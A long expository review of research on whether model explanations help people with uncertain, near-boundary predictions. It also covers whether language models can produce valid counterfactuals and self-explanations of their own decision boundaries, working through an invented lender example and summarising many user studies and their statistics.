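A study should report enough for a reader to work out which inputs it tested. For the lender, that means the decision threshold, the range of scores or probabilities, the reason for the range's width, and whether the cases were selected before or after any recalibration. The study should also report how many cases fall in the range and their share of all applications, because that share depends on the model. With more than two classes, it should report the difference between the two highest probabilities as well as the highest probability.

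Any filter on correctness needs a mention too, along with the model's error rate on the selected cases.

A study that makes a claim about the boundary should check that cases inside the band are closer to the boundary than cases outside the band. The lender could take 50 cases from inside the band and 50 from outside, search for the smallest change that flips each decision, and publish both sets of distances. If the two sets largely overlap, the study has tested explanations of low-confidence predictions, and its results may not hold for cases near the boundary.

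## Whether explanations of uncertain cases help people

If explanations are most informative for uncertain cases, they should help people most on those cases. Testing this requires measuring how well people do on uncertain and confident cases, both with and without explanations. Suppose explanations raise loan officers' accuracy from 55% to 65% on uncertain applications and from 90% to 93% on confident ones. Gains of 10 and 3 points would fit the claim, although confident cases also leave less room for improvement.

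An explanation might help the officers predict what the model will do, or it might help them make better decisions themselves. An officer who understood the invented lender's model perfectly would know that it approves applicant A. But if the model is calibrated, only 52.5% of applicants like A repay, so the officer can't predict whether A will repay with much better accuracy than a coin toss unless the officer has information that the model lacks.

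### Guessing the class of a text

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine ways of explaining a neural network that classified texts. One dataset had positive and negative Amazon reviews, and the other had scientific abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics. From each dataset they used 100 texts that the network classified with confidence above 0.9 and 100 that it classified with confidence below 0.7. The network had misclassified half of each group.

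For confident texts, participants saw only the three words or phrases that the explanation ranked as the strongest evidence for the predicted class, and guessed the class. For uncertain texts, they saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and three pieces of evidence for that class and three against it, but not the text itself. A right answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost the same amount.

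Besides LIME, the methods included LRP, which traces a class's score back through the network to individual words, and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between that score and the score for a blank text. Grad-CAM-Text uses the slopes of the class scores, and the decision trees imitate the network's final layers. Two baselines picked words or phrases at random.

| Method | Confident reviews | Confident abstracts | Uncertain reviews | Uncertain abstracts |
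|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (words) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| LRP (phrases) | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LRP (words) | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| DeepLIFT (words) | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
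| Random words | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If everyone answered confidently, a score of 0.70 would mean that 85% of the answers were right, and 0.17 would mean 58.5%. LIME was best on texts the classifier was confident about, but no better than random words on uncertain ones. LRP with phrases was the most consistent method on uncertain texts. The decision trees narrowly beat it on uncertain reviews, where even random words did not score significantly below the best method.

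Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did badly on uncertain texts because it found good evidence both for and against the predicted class, which left people undecided. It also showed single words without their context. For one review of kitchen tongs, LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for a positive review, but the reviewer had written that the handles didn't fit comfortably.

LRP's evidence for wrong predictions was often unconvincing, which could lead people to the right answer. For the computer science abstract that the network misclassified as physics, LRP's evidence was "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". These phrases have little to do with physics, and the participant confidently chose computer science, although the network had assigned it a probability of only 0.07.

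LRP's lead, however, came mainly from abstracts that the network had classified correctly, where LRP with phrases scored 0.60 and LIME 0.31. The gap was much smaller on misclassified abstracts, where LRP scored −0.26 and LIME −0.34. Context also seems to have mattered, since LRP scored only −0.06 on uncertain abstracts when it showed single words.

The drop in LIME's scores does not show that its explanations are less informative for uncertain texts, because the two tasks had different right answers. The right answer was the network's predicted class for confident texts, even if the network was wrong, and the true class for uncertain texts. Suppose a method always made the network's prediction clear and people confidently repeated it. The method would score 1 on the confident texts and 0 on the uncertain ones, because half of the network's predictions for the uncertain texts were wrong. It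 would get the same two scores even if the network were equally uncertain about all the texts.

A fair comparison would ask people the same question about both groups of texts and show them the same information.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked participants in every test to predict the model's output. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and people in census data as earning more or less than $50,000.

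In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They went through the 16 cases again with explanations and repeated their predictions for the new cases. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

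One of the explanations showed students how edits could move an input across the decision boundary. The method found a nearby input with the opposite prediction, favouring inputs that needed few edits, and displayed the edits one at a time, with the gap between the two classes' scores after each. If the boundary is the best place to learn about a model, this explanation should have helped students.

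The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with its 95% margin of error. Before seeing explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time on text and 71% on census data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors (rules) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Similar prototype case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Path across the boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
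| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's gain on census data was statistically significant (p = 0.014). If none of the explanations had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. The margins of error are also too wide to show that LIME was better than the path across the boundary.

One film review shows why a path across the boundary may not help. The model gave a positive rating to the original sentence, which described a film as "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The explanation changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique", which made the prediction negative. The students then had to judge a version with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" in place of "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". The model rated this version negative, but knowing one way across the boundary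 did little to help students recognise another. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses were right.

Hase and Bansal's average results are evidence against this way of explaining the boundary. But the researchers balanced their cases by whether the model was right, not by how confident it was, so the averages cannot show whether explanations help more with uncertain cases.

Explanations can also distract people from simple patterns. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience whether blurring part of a photograph would change the prediction of a model that detected trains and buses. Without explanations, participants were right 56.9% of the time. Heat maps of the important pixels did not significantly improve accuracy. Neither did an artificial map designed to reveal the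 answer, although accuracy with that map was 68.1%. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

When participants described the model, 83% of those without explanations mentioned that blurring did not change its negative predictions, compared with 12.5% of those with real heat maps.

### Reviewing suspected game bots

Uncertain cases often go to a human reviewer. Vinay K. and Sankaran (2026), in *Generative AI-based approach for player behavior analysis and gray area identification*, built a system that works this way for an online role-playing game, where some players use programs to play for them. Reviewers judged cases using cards that listed the features that most influenced the model's prediction. Of 500 cases, 277 had predicted probabilities between 0.35 and 0.70. The reviewers agreed with the model on 208 of these, or 75%, and took about 45 seconds per case.

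Vinay K. and Sankaran conclude that explanations improved the reviewers' efficiency. But all the reviewers had the cards, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed, or how long they would have taken, without the cards. The study also reports 21% fewer false positives and 17% fewer false negatives than with automation alone. That comparison measures the effect of adding human reviewers and all their evidence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

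Agreement with the model is a poor measure of success on uncertain cases. If the model was calibrated and flagged players above a probability of 0.5, its verdicts in this range would be right 50% to 70% of the time. A reviewer who made no mistakes would therefore agree with it on at most about 70% of cases, and on about 59% if the probabilities were spread evenly over the range. Agreement of 75% could mean that reviewers deferred to the model too often, that they made the same mistakes as the model, or that the model was more accurate than its probabilities implied.

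### Varying confidence and explanation together

Explanations might help with uncertain cases by warning people that the model is unsure. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) suggest that no feature may stand out in such cases, so the explanation may look ambivalent and make people more careful. In their experiments on predicting incomes, a confidence score helped people judge when to trust the model, but feature attributions had no perceivable effect.

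The invented lender shows how the warning can fail. For A, SHAP's contributions are −2 for income and +0.1 for debt. For B, they are +2 for income and 0 for debt. A's explanation looks as one-sided as B's because the average applicant is well inside the approved region, and A's low income cancels that advantage, leaving A near the boundary. The explanation would look ambivalent only if the average applicant were also near the boundary.

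In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations at two levels of certainty. They showed 208 people eight claims that a language model had judged true or false. One group saw an explanation of each verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents that each verdict was based on. Participants then chose to use the verdict or ask for more research. The table shows how often they used the verdict.

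| | Control | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| High certainty | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

People relied more on high-certainty verdicts, but the type of explanation made no significant difference at either level of certainty (p = 0.749 for the interaction). Explanations also did little to help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The control group used correct verdicts 37 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. The gap was also 37 points when people saw an explanation of the model's verdict, and 39 when they saw an explanation of its uncertainty.

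The documents may have made the explanations less necessary. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw explanations.

Participants rated explanations as more useful when certainty was high (5.2 out of 7) than when it was low (4.7), but the control group's ratings were also lower at low certainty. Explanations were rated about 0.5 points higher than the control at low certainty and 0.1 to 0.4 points higher at high certainty, so the drop may not contradict the claim about uncertain cases. Such ratings are weak evidence, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students did better with explanations they rated highly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate than they were with the AI's prediction alone.

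Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 288 people and eight loan applications. Some participants had no AI help, and some saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The rest also saw an explanation in the form of similar applications, SHAP values, rules or counterfactuals. The AI's confidence was between 9% and 43% for half of the applications and between 68% and 85% for the other half. Its confidence level did not significantly change how the explanations affected people's accuracy, their reliance on the AI or how difficult they found the task.

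These two experiments don't rule out a modest benefit, since each participant saw only four low-confidence cases. It is also unclear how well those cases match a probability band such as 0.4 to 0.6, because both studies derived their confidence scores from entropy. A score of 31% in a two-class task cannot be the probability of the predicted class, which is always at least 50%.

A bigger problem is that the AI's confidence in these experiments was a poor guide to whether it was right. Warren and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect verdicts across both levels of certainty. In Cau and Spano's main test, two of the four high-confidence predictions were wrong, compared with one of the four low-confidence ones. These designs help separate the effects of confidence and correctness, but a calibrated model makes more mistakes when it is uncertain. If explanations mainly help people catch mistakes,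 they will be more useful for uncertain cases in practice than in experiments like these. Counterfactuals may work this way, since in Cau and Spano's exploratory results they seemed to improve decisions mainly when the AI was wrong.

Feature attributions may have the opposite effect. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), they made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Suppose an explanation makes loan officers switch to the model's verdict in an extra 10% of cases, and the model is right in a share q of those cases. Each switch to a correct verdict fixes an error and each switch to an incorrect one creates an error, so accuracy changes by

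0.10 × (q − (1 − q)) = 0.10 × (2q − 1).

The gain is half a percentage point for cases like A, where q is 0.525, and 9.6 points for cases like B, where q is 0.982. An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow a calibrated model therefore helps them more when the model is confident.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result for uncertain cases. Participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with the help of an AI agent, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session and gave numbers and detailed justifications in the other. People did worse when the agent's diagnosis was uncertain, but the more detailed explanations particularly improved their performance in those cases. The numbers alone might account for some of the benefit, since a precise likelihood is most useful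 when several diagnoses are plausible.

The content of an explanation may matter more than the model's confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study likewise said they based their decisions on the documents more often than on the explanations or the certainty score. People can use such evidence to check an answer without knowing anything about the model's decision boundary.

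## Whether language models can describe their own decision boundaries

Some of the AI systems in these experiments were language models (the programs behind chatbots), which can write their own explanations. A lender could describe applicant B in a sentence, ask a language model whether to grant the loan, and then ask what would have changed its answer. If the model replies that it would have refused B on an income of £25,000, the lender can start a new conversation, describe B with that income, and see whether the model refuses.

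### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They call a counterfactual valid if the model gives the other answer when given the altered input in a new conversation, and minimal if no smaller change would have had that effect. DiCE finds counterfactuals with a search procedure, but in this study the model has to write one without testing it.

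Measuring minimality requires knowing exactly where the boundary is, so Mayne and colleagues chose tasks small enough to map completely. In the simplest task, the model uses a person's age and education to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 education levels give 1,920 combinations, and the researchers asked each model about all of them. Two other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

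They then computed

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x is the original input, x′ the model's counterfactual and x* the nearest input that gets the other answer. The distance d is the average change across the features, each as a share of its range. CLEAR's boundary error also compares an explanation's change with the required one, but excess distance covers only valid counterfactuals.

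Suppose a language model decided exactly as the invented lender does, and income and debt could each range from £0 to £100,000. B earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. The smallest change that would make the model refuse B is a drop in income to just under £10,000, which is a distance of 0.1. If the model proposed an income of £0 and a debt of £100,000, the counterfactual would be valid, but its excess distance would be 0.5. A counterfactual that only lowered B's income to £25,000 would be invalid, because the model would still approve B.

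The seven models made both mistakes, depending on the request. When Mayne and colleagues asked only for a counterfactual, an average of 97% of replies on the income task were valid, but the changes were too large. OpenAI's o3 gave valid replies for every input in all three tasks, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to change a house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest allowed house 46% of the time. The model would value such a house above $1.5 million, but this example reveals almost nothing about where the boundary is.

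When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell to 36%. The table shows the percentage of all inputs on that task for which each model found a minimal counterfactual.

| Model | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 8.8 |
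| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.7 | 31.1 |
| o3 | 4.3 | 26.2 |

The few valid replies to the second request were very close to minimal, with average excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. This is less impressive than it looks, because a small change crosses the boundary only if the input was already near it. For example, A would lose the loan if A's income fell by £1,000, but B would still get it after a £5,000 cut. A model that always proposed small changes would do better on cases near the boundary even if it had no information about where the boundary is.

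Newer models have since replaced all seven, but greater capability might not solve the problem, since the more capable of the seven did not consistently do better than the others.

### Why the models miss

A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so a counterfactual might fail only because the boundary moved. Mayne and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, using 50 rewordings of the question and a setting that makes the answers more random. The predictions were stable except in a narrow strip around the boundary. 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings, so an unstable boundary explains few of this model's failures.

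Trouble measuring distance doesn't explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Given an input and four alternatives, these models picked the alternative nearest to the input 98% to 100% of the time, while the other models did so 58% to 72% of the time.

A better explanation is that the models do not try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model compared distances correctly, but it often wrote as if the decision were made by another system that it could not examine. Instructing it to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training does not reward a model for learning how it would answer in a separate conversation.

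In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had already tested validity on six text datasets, including film reviews, census descriptions and school mathematics problems. They told the model which answer the altered text should produce. They measured how much of the text the model changed, but not how much it needed to change, so their results cannot show whether the counterfactuals were minimal.

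On the census descriptions, Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer to 67% of its own counterfactuals in a new conversation, compared with 99% when the original prediction and the request for a counterfactual were still in the context. A user who checks a counterfactual by asking a follow-up question in the same chat may therefore get a misleading confirmation.

Most of the models produced valid counterfactuals for less than 10% of the mathematics problems. For example, one model had to alter a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its altered problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26. Failures like this are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the task also requires working backwards from an answer and then solving the new problem.

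### Predicting answers to nearby inputs

A model that cannot locate its boundary may still give useful information about how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar input. The procedure was like Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, but with five other language models as observers instead of students.

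Observers who already predict well have less room to improve, so the researchers defined

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 1 means explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they make no difference, and a negative value means they mislead. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the gain was 9.55/27.5, or about 0.35.

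The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In the six ordinary tabular datasets, the new case came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gains were about 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are both far more capable than Gemma 3 4B.

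The gain shrank as the new cases moved further away. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, it fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues let one, then three, then five features change. An explanation of one decision seems to describe mostly how the model behaves near that case, as one would expect of a surrogate fitted around a single input.

Most of the gain remained when the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, a model's own explanation added 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points over the replacement, or roughly 5% to 12% of the total gain. This difference is some evidence of self-knowledge, but its small size suggests that observers benefit mainly from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

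Explanations also reduced the observers' tendency to expect too many answers to change. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so 12% to 20% of the time.

Some explanations were badly wrong. After reading the explanation, all five observers made the wrong prediction in about 6% to 9% of cases with the larger models and up to 15% with the smallest. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

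### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result on more varied material. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and used an AI agent to look for unexpected behaviour and then edit the prompt to find out what caused the behaviour.

For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code defined a function with two inputs named "max" and "min", and the model wrongly took "max" to be the largest number the function could return. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

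The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the frequency by at most 15. An observer read the original conversation and judged whether each claim was true. The main experiment tested tools that read a model's internal activity, and none improved the observer's judgements. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the observer and Gemma-3-27B as the target, the AUC was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one.

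In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B wrote their own explanations, which did not help any of five observers. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on the agent's findings to name causes and the edits that demonstrated them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations described specific effects confidently and were often wrong.

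Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no. In one test, users stated an opinion before asking a moral question, and the researchers asked the model whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B always answered no. After training on claims about other prompts, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of the others. Qwen3.5-397B answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in none of the others.

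*Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a small model needed training to explain its own behaviour accurately. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, its explanations matched its behaviour 14% to 18% of the time, far less often than after training.

A model can learn to predict its own behaviour without examining itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about the behaviour of one of them. Whichever model the data described, the other learned to predict its behaviour equally well. This conflicts with the small advantage for self-explanations found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, although that study compared written explanations rather than trained predictions.

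### Follow-up questions

Two other studies from 2026 used questions instead of tabular cases. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked observers to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. The explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when the observer was a weaker language model and by about 15 when it was a stronger one. Some of this gain may have come from observers being more willing to guess. Without explanations, the weaker observer was right 40.5% of the time on one type of question. This is below chance, probably because observers could decline to answer and a refusal counted as a mistake.

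The explanations helped people far less. They raised 28 participants' accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. But they made the participants much more confident in their predictions, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared the reasoning a model wrote before answering questions about short passages with the justification it wrote afterwards. The reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions of the model's answer to another question about the same passage by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the justification raised it by only about 3 to 4.5.

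Much of that larger gain may come from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention the office in the follow-up question, so the observer could predict the model's answer without learning how the model decides.

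In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, explanations written for the user were more helpful than the reasoning traces of the Qwen 3 models. The traces were more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant points harder to find. Each new case also described a different person or situation, so the traces could not contain the answer to a follow-up question about a shared passage.

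### Why the results differ

Producing a minimal counterfactual is much harder than helping someone predict a nearby answer. Suppose the invented lender's model gave this explanation for B's approval: income counts in an applicant's favour and debt counts against. An observer could correctly predict approval for anyone with B's debt and a higher income, or B's income and less debt. But the observer could not work out that B would be refused the loan at an income just below £10,000, because the explanation gives the direction of the boundary without the distance to it.

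The nearby cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* don't have to be near the boundary either. Mayne and colleagues grouped numbers into ranges, so changing a patient's age from under 40 to over 60 counted as one change. They balanced the new cases by the true outcome instead of choosing cases where the model's answer was about to change. Their positive result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that models cannot locate their boundaries.

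The conflict with Karvonen and colleagues' findings is harder to explain this way, because both studies asked observers to predict the effect of a change. Both studies also tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had a gain of 29% on the tabular cases but did not help with the unexpected behaviours. The model reasoned before answering in the tabular study but not in the other, which may account for part of the difference.

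The material probably matters more. Most people would list similar reasons for predicting heart disease, and a model that uses those reasons can explain itself by repeating them. Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour with no obvious reason, such as an error caused by the names in a piece of code. A conventional explanation will usually miss such causes.

The observer's ability matters too. The table gives the change in accuracy when observers saw a model's own explanations.

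| Study | Weaker observers | Stronger observers |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | 11 to 12 points | About 5 points |
| Hong and Roth, January 2026 | 30 to 32 points | 15 to 16 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues, untrained explanations | No gain | No gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues, trained explanations | Gain | Loss |

Stronger observers gained less from explanations, only partly because they had less room to improve. Explanations also removed a smaller share of their errors, slightly less than a quarter in the first row, compared with about a third for weaker observers. A capable observer can presumably work out much of a conventional explanation without help, so gains measured with weak observers may overstate how much an expert would learn.

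### Uncertain cases for a language model

The lender's original model always gives A the same probability. A language model may approve A in one conversation and refuse A in the next, but asking it the same question many times gives an estimate of its probability of approval. If it approves A in 16 of 30 conversations, the estimate is 0.53, and A is an uncertain case.

This estimate is rough with only 30 samples. An applicant whose true probability is 0.5 gets an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6 only about 80% of the time, and one whose true probability is 0.7 gets an estimate in that range about 16% of the time. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 samples per prompt.

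The estimate also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. If the model answers with a single word and the two possible answers differ by 1 in score, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore affects a probability band in the same way as multiplying the lender's scores.

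*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses a much broader definition, under which a prompt is "behaviorally uncertain" unless every sample shows the same behaviour. By this definition, between 23% and 88% of prompts were uncertain, depending on the model and the test. The definition includes prompts on which the model shows one behaviour almost every time, and more of them as the number of samples grows. A model that answers yes 99% of the time has about a 10% chance of giving both answers in 10 samples, but a 63% chance in 100.

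In these uncertain cases, the models decided what to do while reasoning. The probability of the final word, measured after the reasoning, may therefore be close to 1 even if another run would reach the opposite answer. Running a reasoning model several times from the start is a better way to find its uncertain cases.

None of these studies compares self-explanations for prompts with intermediate shares with those for prompts with shares near 0 or 1. Karvonen and colleagues measured shares, but used them to find the effects of edits. They also filtered out behaviour that changed unpredictably with small differences in wording, which probably removed many cases near a boundary. In one test they selected claims with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, but these were the observer's probabilities, not the target model's.

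The closest evidence is the confidence that models stated in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Explanations raised observers' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence, 10.2 when it reported medium and 4.5 when it reported low. These gains are about 37%, 32% and 11% of the possible improvement. This counts against the claim that explanations are most informative for uncertain cases, but models rarely reported low confidence, and the pattern was inconsistent among the smaller open models. Stated confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, since low-confidence answers were right 68% of the time and high-confidence answers 57%.

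Randomness in the answers could also produce this pattern. If a model approves an applicant 55% of the time, an observer who knows that figure can predict a single answer with at most 55% accuracy. An observer who starts at 50% can then achieve a normalized gain of at most 10%, however good the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking each question repeatedly. Qwen3-32B's explanations had a gain of 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B's had 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. A fair comparison of uncertain and confident prompts would need a separate limit for each group.

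It would also have to give credit for admitting indecision. In one moral dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 explained that its choice was arbitrary. That may accurately describe an uncertain case, but it does not help an observer who has to predict a single answer. If observers instead predicted how often the model would give each answer, such an explanation could score well.
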